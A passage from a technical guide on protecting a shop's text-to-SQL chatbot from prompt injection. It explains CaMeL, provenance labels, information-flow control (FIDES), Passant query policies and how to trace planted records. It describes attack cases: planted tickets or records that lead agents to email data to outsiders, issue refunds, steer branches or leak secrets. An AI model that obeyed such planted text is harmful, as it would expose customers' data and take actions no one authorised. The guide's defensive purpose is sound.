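The guarantee can fail when several agents work together. In another test, a coordinating agent asked a SQL agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. All three ran CaMeL. A planted database record contained a request to send the data to an outside email address as well. The record didn't change the first two agents' programs, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its instruction to the third agent.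 That agent's planner treated the planted request as part of its user's instruction and added the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message between agents into two parts. One contains the instruction, and the other contains values that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Chat history creates the same weakness in a SQL chain, and the researchers warn against carrying an agent's conversation history from one call to the next.

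### The cost in completed tasks

The same study tested CaMeL on five models, without its optional data policies. On a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, with 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately. None succeeded when the agents also used split messages. The attacks were fixed texts, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

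On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Split messages lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Other 2026 results are less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 AgentDojo attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers adapted CaMeL's published code to their test, which may have affected its score.

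Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on data policies halved CaMeL's task success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent did about as well as CaMeL with its policies off, even though the agent's checks were always on. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and in those two cases the plan had explicitly marked untrusted data as trustworthy.

The loss in performance also depends on how many possibilities the plan has to cover in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The adapted system retained at most 57% of frontier models' performance. Its plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, because they had to cover screens the planner couldn't see.

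Planning is easier with SQL because the schema describes the columns each query will return. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add similar descriptions to the tools in their benchmarks before CaMeL could work well. The drawbacks for the shop may therefore be smaller, but apart from the small *OMNI-LEAK* test, these results don't come from text-to-SQL chatbots.

Most of the failures in the study occurred because the planner had committed to a program before any data arrived. Suppose the shop stores a ticket's status as "Open" and the plan searches for "open". The query returns nothing, and the chatbot reports that there are no open tickets. An ordinary agent could investigate the empty result and correct the capitalization. The shop can let the planner do the same by giving it the row count and the list of possible statuses, as long as customers can't write to that column.

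### What planted text can still do

None of these designs guarantees that an answer is true. If the reading model summarises ten tickets together, a planted ticket can still falsify the summary. Classifying each ticket separately protects the labels on the other nine, but the attacker still controls one label and can submit more tickets.

Planted text can also cause a leak without adding a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan in which the quarantined model reads a user's private notes and an attacker's email, then drafts a reply that is sent to the attacker. Instructions in the email make the model quote the notes. The shop would have the same problem if its chatbot drafted replies using several customers' tickets. The shop's plan should give the quarantined model only tickets from the customer who will receive the reply.

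A plan can also branch on an extracted value:

```python
damaged = ask_reader("Did the item arrive damaged?",
                     t.body, choices=["yes", "no"])
if damaged == "yes":
    refund(t.customer_id)
```

The attacker only has to make the reading model answer "yes". An ordinary lie about a broken teapot would be enough, since the model can't inspect the teapot. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one demonstration, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to an attacker's website, using a step that the plan already contained for dismissing real notices. The shop should therefore assume that an attacker can choose either branch, and have the program queue the refund for an employee instead of paying it.

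Branches can reveal private data too. In another example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the plan sends the attacker a 1 in one branch and a 0 in the other. Neither digit is private, but the choice between them can reveal something about the private text that the quarantined model read. CaMeL's tracking can miss a related leak. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program assigns it a value in a branch that runs. If a secret makes the program skip the assignment, the variable keeps its old value and still counts as public, although that value now reveals the secret.

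### Questions that depend on what customers wrote

To answer some questions, an agent has to read a ticket before choosing what to query. Suppose the employee asks whether the open complaints about charges are justified. One customer writes that the shop charged them twice, and another that they paid £80 for a £60 order. A SQL agent would look for duplicate orders in the first case and for an £80 order in the second. A planner that can't read the tickets can't work out which claims to check.

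The shop can recover part of this by listing the likely claims in advance. For each ticket, the reading model chooses "charged twice", "wrong amount" or "other". For a wrong amount, it also returns the sum the customer claims to have paid, as a number between 0 and 10,000. The plan contains one query for each of the two specific claims:

```sql
-- charged twice
SELECT total, COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $1
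GROUP BY total HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;

-- wrong amount
SELECT id FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $1 AND total = $2;
```

The program takes `$1` from the ticket's `customer_id` column, which the website fills in when the customer logs in, and `$2` from the reading model. A planted ticket can determine which query runs and which amount it searches for, but either query reads only the orders of the customer who sent the ticket. The employee can use the results to see which claims deserve a closer look, but two orders with the same total may both be genuine.

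Tickets marked "other" go straight to the employee's screen. If eight of ten complaints fit the two listed claims, the chatbot checks those eight and the employee reads the remaining two. The chatbot won't discover a cause that nobody listed, such as a discount code that stopped working at checkout. An employee who notices this in the "other" tickets can ask a new question, and the planner will write new queries. The employee should describe the problem in their own words, because pasting a customer's sentences into the question would put outside text in the planner's prompt.

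## Recording where data came from and limiting what it can influence

The shop can keep customers' text away from the planner only if it knows which columns contain that text. A developer can list those columns from memory when there are three tables, but a data warehouse may have hundreds of columns that scheduled jobs fill from other systems, and a column's name often doesn't show who wrote its contents. Wang and colleagues list failure to check where data came from as one of the eight weaknesses they identified in data agents.

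A *provenance label* on a value records who or what wrote it and how far the company trusts that writer. *Information-flow control* carries these labels along as programs copy and combine values, and enforces rules on where each value may go and what it may influence. A program can then block a risky action based on the labels of the data that influenced it, without having to recognise an attack in the text.

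### Labelling data when it arrives

The shop can add two columns to `tickets`, one for the source of the row and one for its trust level: 0 for outside users, 1 for business partners and 2 for staff. The customer's browser must not supply these values, or an attacker could label a ticket as staff text. A trigger, which is a function that the database runs whenever a row arrives, can set them instead:

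```sql
CREATE FUNCTION label_ticket() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  NEW.source := session_user;
  NEW.trust := CASE WHEN session_user = 'helpdesk'
               THEN 2 ELSE 0 END;
  RETURN NEW;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER label_new_ticket BEFORE INSERT ON tickets
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION label_ticket();
```

Here `session_user` is the login that opened the database connection. The website and the help desk software use different logins, so the trigger can tell them apart. It overwrites any label the client sends.

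When an employee closes a ticket, the help desk's login updates the row, but the customer still wrote the body. Running the same function again would raise the ticket's trust level to 2, so the trigger for updates should keep the lower of the old level and the new writer's level.

A login shows which program stored the text, but not always who wrote it. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a ticket, the customer's words receive the trust level meant for staff. The safest choice is to treat every ticket body as outside text, whoever typed it.

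In the row's other columns, the database generates the ID, the website fills in the customer ID, and staff set the status. A single label for the row has to reflect its least trusted part, so it would mark even the ID as untrusted. A short list of column labels is more precise and takes little work, because `tickets.body` always contains outside text and the shop's own checkout always writes `orders.total`. Row labels are necessary only where several kinds of writer share a column, as when a nightly job adds a marketplace's orders to the shop's own.

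### Imports and summary tables

The nightly job that copies tickets to a warehouse uses one of the company's own logins. A trigger there that looked only at the login would mark every customer's complaint as internal data. The job has to copy the original labels, and when it combines several tickets it has to combine their labels too:

```sql
INSERT INTO customer_summary
  (customer_id, complaints, trust, ticket_ids)
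SELECT customer_id, string_agg(body, ' / '),
       MIN(trust), array_agg(id)
FROM tickets GROUP BY customer_id;
```

`MIN(trust)` gives each summary the trust level of its least trusted ticket. The list of ticket IDs lets the shop find the summary if one of those tickets turns out to be planted.

The import program should label partner data according to the feed it is reading, because the partner's file could contain any label. The program can accept a trust level from the file only if it is lower than the one assigned to the feed. Imported column comments need labels too, since the false comment about tax reached the shop through the same import as the orders. The safe default for data stored before the shop introduced labels is 0.

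### Labels for query results

A value computed from several inputs takes the lowest trust level among them:

trust(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = min(trust(x₁), …, trust(xₙ))

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each value a trust label and a secrecy label that lists who may read it. Only people who may read every input may read the result. If customer 7 and the support team may read a ticket, and customer 7 and the accounts team may read an order, then only customer 7 may read a text that draws on both. Combining data can lower the trust level or shorten the list of readers, but it can never raise the trust level or add readers.

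The minimum rule treats every contributing row alike. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) showed that a database can also record how rows contributed. They give each input row a variable and each result row a polynomial. When a query joins two rows, the database multiplies their variables. When a query can produce the same result row in several ways, the database adds the expressions for each way. The *semiring* in the title is a set of values with addition and multiplication that follow the rules of whole numbers, but without subtraction.

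Suppose customer 7 has two open tickets, numbers 52 and 57, and the employee asks which customers have an open ticket:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT c.id
FROM customers c JOIN tickets t ON t.customer_id = c.id
WHERE t.status = 'open';
```

Customer 7 appears once in the result. If *c* stands for the customer's row and *t*₅₂ and *t*₅₇ for the tickets, the polynomial of that result row is

*c* · *t*₅₂ + *c* · *t*₅₇

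The shop can answer different questions by substituting different values:

- With 1 for every variable, the polynomial equals 2, the number of ways to derive the row.
- With 0 for *t*₅₇, one term remains, so customer 7 would still be in the result if the shop deleted ticket 57.
- For trust levels, multiplication becomes the minimum and addition the maximum. Suppose the customer's row has level 2, an employee entered ticket 52 after a phone call (level 2), and ticket 57 came from the web form (level 0). The result is max(min(2, 2), min(2, 0)) = 2.

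The answer of 2 means trusted rows alone are enough to put customer 7 on the list. Taking the maximum is valid only for that kind of question. If the employee asks for the text of the customer's complaints, ticket 57 contributes some of the words, so the combined text has level 0 under the minimum rule.

A plain list of contributing rows would miss such differences. In an example from Green and colleagues, two result rows depend on the same input rows, *r* and *s*, but their polynomials are 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. If a company stops trusting *r*, it loses the first result, because *r* appears in both terms, but it can still derive the second from *s* alone.

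Green and colleagues prove that substituting values into the polynomial gives the same labels as running the query on labelled data, for queries built from selections, projections, joins and unions. The database can therefore compute the polynomial once and reuse it when the company changes its mind about a source.

### Instructions and false values

A single trust level doesn't separate whether a value could carry an outsider's instruction from whether it could be false. For example, the number of open tickets depends on rows that customers wrote, so the minimum rule gives it level 0. The number 12 can't contain an instruction to change an email address, but it can still be misleading, because an attacker may have submitted ten of the twelve tickets.

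| Value | Could carry an outsider's instruction | Could an outsider make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket body | yes | yes |
| Number of open tickets | no | yes |
| Complaint reason chosen from a list | no | yes |
| Column comment from a partner | yes | yes |
| Total calculated by the shop's checkout | no | no |

The two properties need different rules. The minimum rule works for falsehood because a calculation can't make a false input true. Whether the result can carry an instruction also depends on its type. `COUNT(*)` turns ticket bodies into a number, but `MAX(body)` returns the complete text of whichever ticket comes last alphabetically. A program that trusted the result of any aggregate function would therefore trust a planted ticket's text if `MAX(body)` returned it.

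Costa and colleagues include the data type in the label. They rank types by how much information each can hold, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence an action, because the sender controls only one bit. One bit can still do harm when an action depends on it alone, as in the refund example.

### Checking labels before each action

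To enforce the labels, the program also keeps a label for the model's *context*, which is all the text in its prompt. This label starts at 2, when the context holds only the developer's instructions and the employee's question. When a query returns a ticket body, the program lowers the label to 0 and doesn't raise it for the rest of the conversation. After that, if a call would change data or send something out of the system, the program either blocks it or asks the employee to approve it.

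If a planted ticket then makes the model write an UPDATE statement, the program blocks the statement. The program doesn't have to check whether the ticket is malicious, so disguising the ticket doesn't help the attacker.

Costa and colleagues check two policies just before each tool call. The trust policy allows a consequential action only if the context that led to it is trusted. The reader policy allows the agent to send information only to people who are permitted to read it. With the reader policy alone, a planted ticket could still influence which permitted message the agent sends, but the policy limits what that message can reveal. The trust policy alone would let an employee deliberately send confidential data, because nobody else's text had influenced the request.

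An ordinary agent can do very little under these policies once it has read a ticket. The researchers' own agent, FIDES, delays these restrictions. When a tool returns a value that would lower the context's label, FIDES stores the value and shows the model only a name for it. Trusted fields from the same result remain visible. The model can pass the name to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. Unlike CaMeL, which writes its program before any data arrive, FIDES chooses its next step after each result.

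The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, using GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. The table shows the number of successful attacks on GPT-4o and the share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged across the benchmark's four environments.

| Agent | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
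| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 50% | 61% |

The checks stopped every attack on both agents, and hiding values recovered some of the lost tasks, especially with the stronger model. Some failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. FIDES also makes extra calls to the quarantined model, and Costa and colleagues have not optimised its speed or reported how much time it adds.

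The zero is less general than it looks. AgentDojo has no provenance labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This guaranteed that their labels covered every attack, but a real company might overlook a column. They also excluded attacks that only changed the agent's text, such as one that made it recommend a particular destination to a traveller. They don't try to prevent these, because the agent takes no unauthorised action and reveals no confidential data. In the shop, such an attack would produce the false answer that nobody is complaining.

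Labels can also miss influence that leaves no trace in the data. Costa and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent an agent from revealing a secret through its choice between two harmless messages. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES-style tracking on 40 scenarios in which outside data affected an agent's decisions only indirectly, and the tracking missed 23. The paper's own tool, NeuroTaint, missed three, though its developers also wrote the benchmark.

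FIDES tracks labels within one task, but an employee may ask several questions in a row. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that carries labels from one question to the next. A quarantined model's output keeps the labels of its inputs, so an attacker can't make planted text trusted by having that model rephrase it. If the program repeats a step for each item in a list, the results inherit the list's label. The system also checks what the agent displays to the user. A shop that allowed only trusted text on the screen could not show a summary of complaints. It could instead allow the summary and add a note that it relies on statements from customers.

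### Policies inside the database

FIDES checks tool calls, so it needs correct labels on whatever a query returns. Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, propose enforcing policies on the query itself. Administrators write them in a language called PGN (Provenance Guard Notation), which resembles SQL. The shop could use it to make sure that no job drops the labels when it fills the summary table:

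```
SOURCE tickets
SINK customer_summary
CONSTRAINT customer_summary.trust <= MIN(tickets.trust)
ON FAIL KILL
```

`SOURCE` names the table that a query reads, and `SINK` names the table it writes to. `CONSTRAINT` sets a condition on each new row and the rows it came from. `ON FAIL KILL` cancels a query that violates the condition, while `ON FAIL REMOVE` would only drop the offending row. An optional `DIMENSION` clause brings in other tables, such as the database's list of users, so that a policy can depend on who is asking. The policy restricts what a query may do with rows from `tickets`, whereas a column permission would restrict who may read them.

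Summers and Wu also suggest blocking the flow of untrusted rows into results that a program will put in a prompt:

```
SOURCE tickets
CONSTRAINT MIN(tickets.trust) >= 2
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

A layer called Passant enforces such policies by rewriting each query before the database runs it. If the model asks for the number of tickets per customer, the rewritten query is equivalent to

```sql
SELECT customer_id, COUNT(*) FROM tickets
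GROUP BY customer_id HAVING MIN(trust) >= 2;
```

This example also shows why the shop needs to distinguish instructions from false values. The policy removes the count for every customer who used the web form, although a count can't carry an instruction. The shop could instead adapt a privacy policy from the paper that requires each result row to draw on more than one person's data. That policy would allow counts over several customers, but it would also allow a query that joined several customers' complaints into one string.

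The rewriting is fast because the database computes the condition during the query instead of first storing each result row's full provenance. On TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business queries, Summers and Wu measured an average overhead of about 0% across five database systems, including PostgreSQL. In detailed tests on one of them, DuckDB, the overhead stayed below 10% for every query except one, which contained an EXISTS condition that Passant had to rewrite as a join. A method that stored provenance slowed two of the queries by 2,000% to 75,000%. These tests used a simple policy that removed no rows, which Summers and Wu expect to be the slowest case.

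In another test, Passant and GPT-5.2 each checked 1,000 updates to records that had to pass through fixed stages. Of these updates, 30% broke the rules. Both systems classified every update correctly, but Passant was about 100 times faster.

Passant doesn't cover SQL features such as negation, recursion and window functions, so it may not handle a question about which customers have no open tickets. The paper reports near-zero overhead in running time but gives no task success rate for agents, so it doesn't show how many useful questions the policies would block. Passant also covers only single queries, and the paper leaves policies that span an agent's successive steps to future work. In an earlier paper, Summers and colleagues pointed out that provenance polynomials do not extend to agent workflows that use outside tools. The shop would therefore need both kinds of check, with the database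 labelling each result and the chatbot's program using that label when the model proposes its next action.

### When labels spread to everything

Almost every useful table about customers contains something a customer wrote. In the shop, customers supply their names as well as their tickets, so even a list of the ten biggest customers lowers the context to 0. If most conversations reach that level within one or two queries, the labels no longer distinguish risky actions from ordinary ones, and employees will ask for the checks to be turned off. Security researchers call this *label creep*, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it label explosion.

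The AgentDojo results support the objection. With GPT-4o and no attack, the checks cut the ordinary agent's task success from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack environment. Many of the restrictions may also be unnecessary. *Ghost in the Agent* includes 140 scenarios in which outside data had no influence on the action, and FIDES-style tracking flagged 94 of them.

The objection is weaker for a chatbot that only answers questions. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes today's data agents as largely read-only. If the shop's chatbot can't change data or send messages, the trust policy has nothing to block, and a low label doesn't hinder the employee. The labels then add little protection against theft or changes, because the chatbot's permissions already prevent them. For an agent that also updates tickets, the shop has to slow the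 spread of low labels.

Column-level labels prevent one untrusted free-text field from making the whole row untrusted. The planner can read ticket IDs, dates, statuses and order totals without lowering the context's trust level, and the program hides only names and ticket bodies. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked FIDES to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. It treated amounts and dates as trusted, found an unusually large amount and changed the password without reading the untrusted descriptions. The action followed the rules, but the agent judged the transaction on partial evidence. Somebody also has to maintain the labels, and one wrong label can let planted text through.

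**Typed extraction**, which turns a ticket into a number or a choice from a list, lets the planner use some of what customers wrote. It requires a deliberate exception to the minimum rule, because the extracted answer still comes from a level 0 source. Security engineers call such an exception *endorsement* when it accepts untrusted data and *declassification* when it releases secret data. Each extraction requires extra model calls and loses any information that doesn't fit the list.

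**Separate tasks** limit how far a label spreads. *APPA* (2026) keeps a label for each line of work within an agent's task, so reading a ticket in one doesn't restrict the others. It also allows each tool to have its own minimum trust level. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how labels for sensitive data spread among several agents, without running any model. Most tests used 1,000 artificial tasks with 20 tool calls each. When four of the calls introduced sensitive data, the share of restricted calls was about five percentage points higher for five agents communicating through a central coordinator than for five communicating directly.

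Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread. Adding agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement prevented the loss completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification. The shop can apply this by keeping the component that reads tickets separate from the one that updates orders.

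**Finer tracking** estimates which inputs influenced an action. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the labels of inputs that appear to flow into a tool call. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the method removed 50.0% of the label creep but missed a flow in 3.9% of runs. No attack got past a trust policy in the tests. The shop would be replacing a fixed rule with an estimate, which an attacker might learn to manipulate.

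**Human approval** lets an employee permit an action that a rule based on labels would block. Suppose the chatbot proposes four updates or messages a day, three of them after reading tickets. The rule allows one without approval, so the employee reviews the other three. If column labels and typed extraction keep the context trusted in two of those three cases, the employee reviews only one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites recent work in which a planner that takes labels into account needs fewer approvals while completing at least as many tasks.

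Labels can also improve approval requests. The program can show the customer's old and new email addresses and state that the new one came from ticket 57, which a different customer wrote through the web form. An employee can judge that much more easily than an UPDATE statement. The program has to write this description itself, since planted text could influence any explanation from the model. Employees may still tire of approving requests.

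### Tracing a planted record

Suppose the shop discovers that ticket 57 was planted. It needs to know who received an answer based on it, what the chatbot did afterwards and where the text went. The chatbot's program therefore has to record each question with the employee's name, the SQL, the answer, the tool calls and the IDs of the rows the model read. The shop can then search that record:

```sql
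SELECT q.asked_at, q.employee, q.question, q.answer
FROM questions q
JOIN rows_read r ON r.question_id = q.id
WHERE r.table_name = 'tickets' AND r.row_id = 57;
```

In the earlier example with 20 questions spread evenly over a day, the chatbot read a planted ticket four times before newer tickets replaced it. The search would find those four answers. Without row IDs, the shop would have to check every answer since the ticket arrived.

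The search must continue through anything that used those answers. Later questions in the same conversation may have included the ticket in their prompts. If the chatbot wrote a note or changed a record after reading the ticket, everyone who read that note is affected as well. The summary table has a list of ticket IDs for this purpose:

```sql
SELECT customer_id FROM customer_summary
WHERE 57 = ANY(ticket_ids);
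```

The shop has to delete ticket 57 and rebuild these summaries. Provenance polynomials can show which other results need attention. Setting *t*₅₇ to 0 removes any result whose every term contains *t*₅₇. Customer 7 stays on the list of people with open tickets because that result has a term without *t*₅₇. Green and colleagues developed the method partly to trace deletions in this way, in a project on sharing data between organisations.

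Some queries, such as a count of open tickets, are harder to trace. The count returns no IDs, so a log of the rows the model read doesn't connect the result to ticket 57. Passant doesn't help because it stays fast by not storing which rows contributed to each result. Storing full provenance for every query could slow the database too much. The shop can instead save the SQL and the time of each question, restore a backup from that time in a separate database, and run the query with and without the ticket.

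The log shows which answers the ticket could have influenced, but not which ones it changed. To find out, the shop can repeat each question on the restored copy several times with the ticket and several times without it, since a model's answers vary even when the data stay the same. The shop should first switch off the chatbot's write access and outside connections, because the planted instructions will reach the model again.
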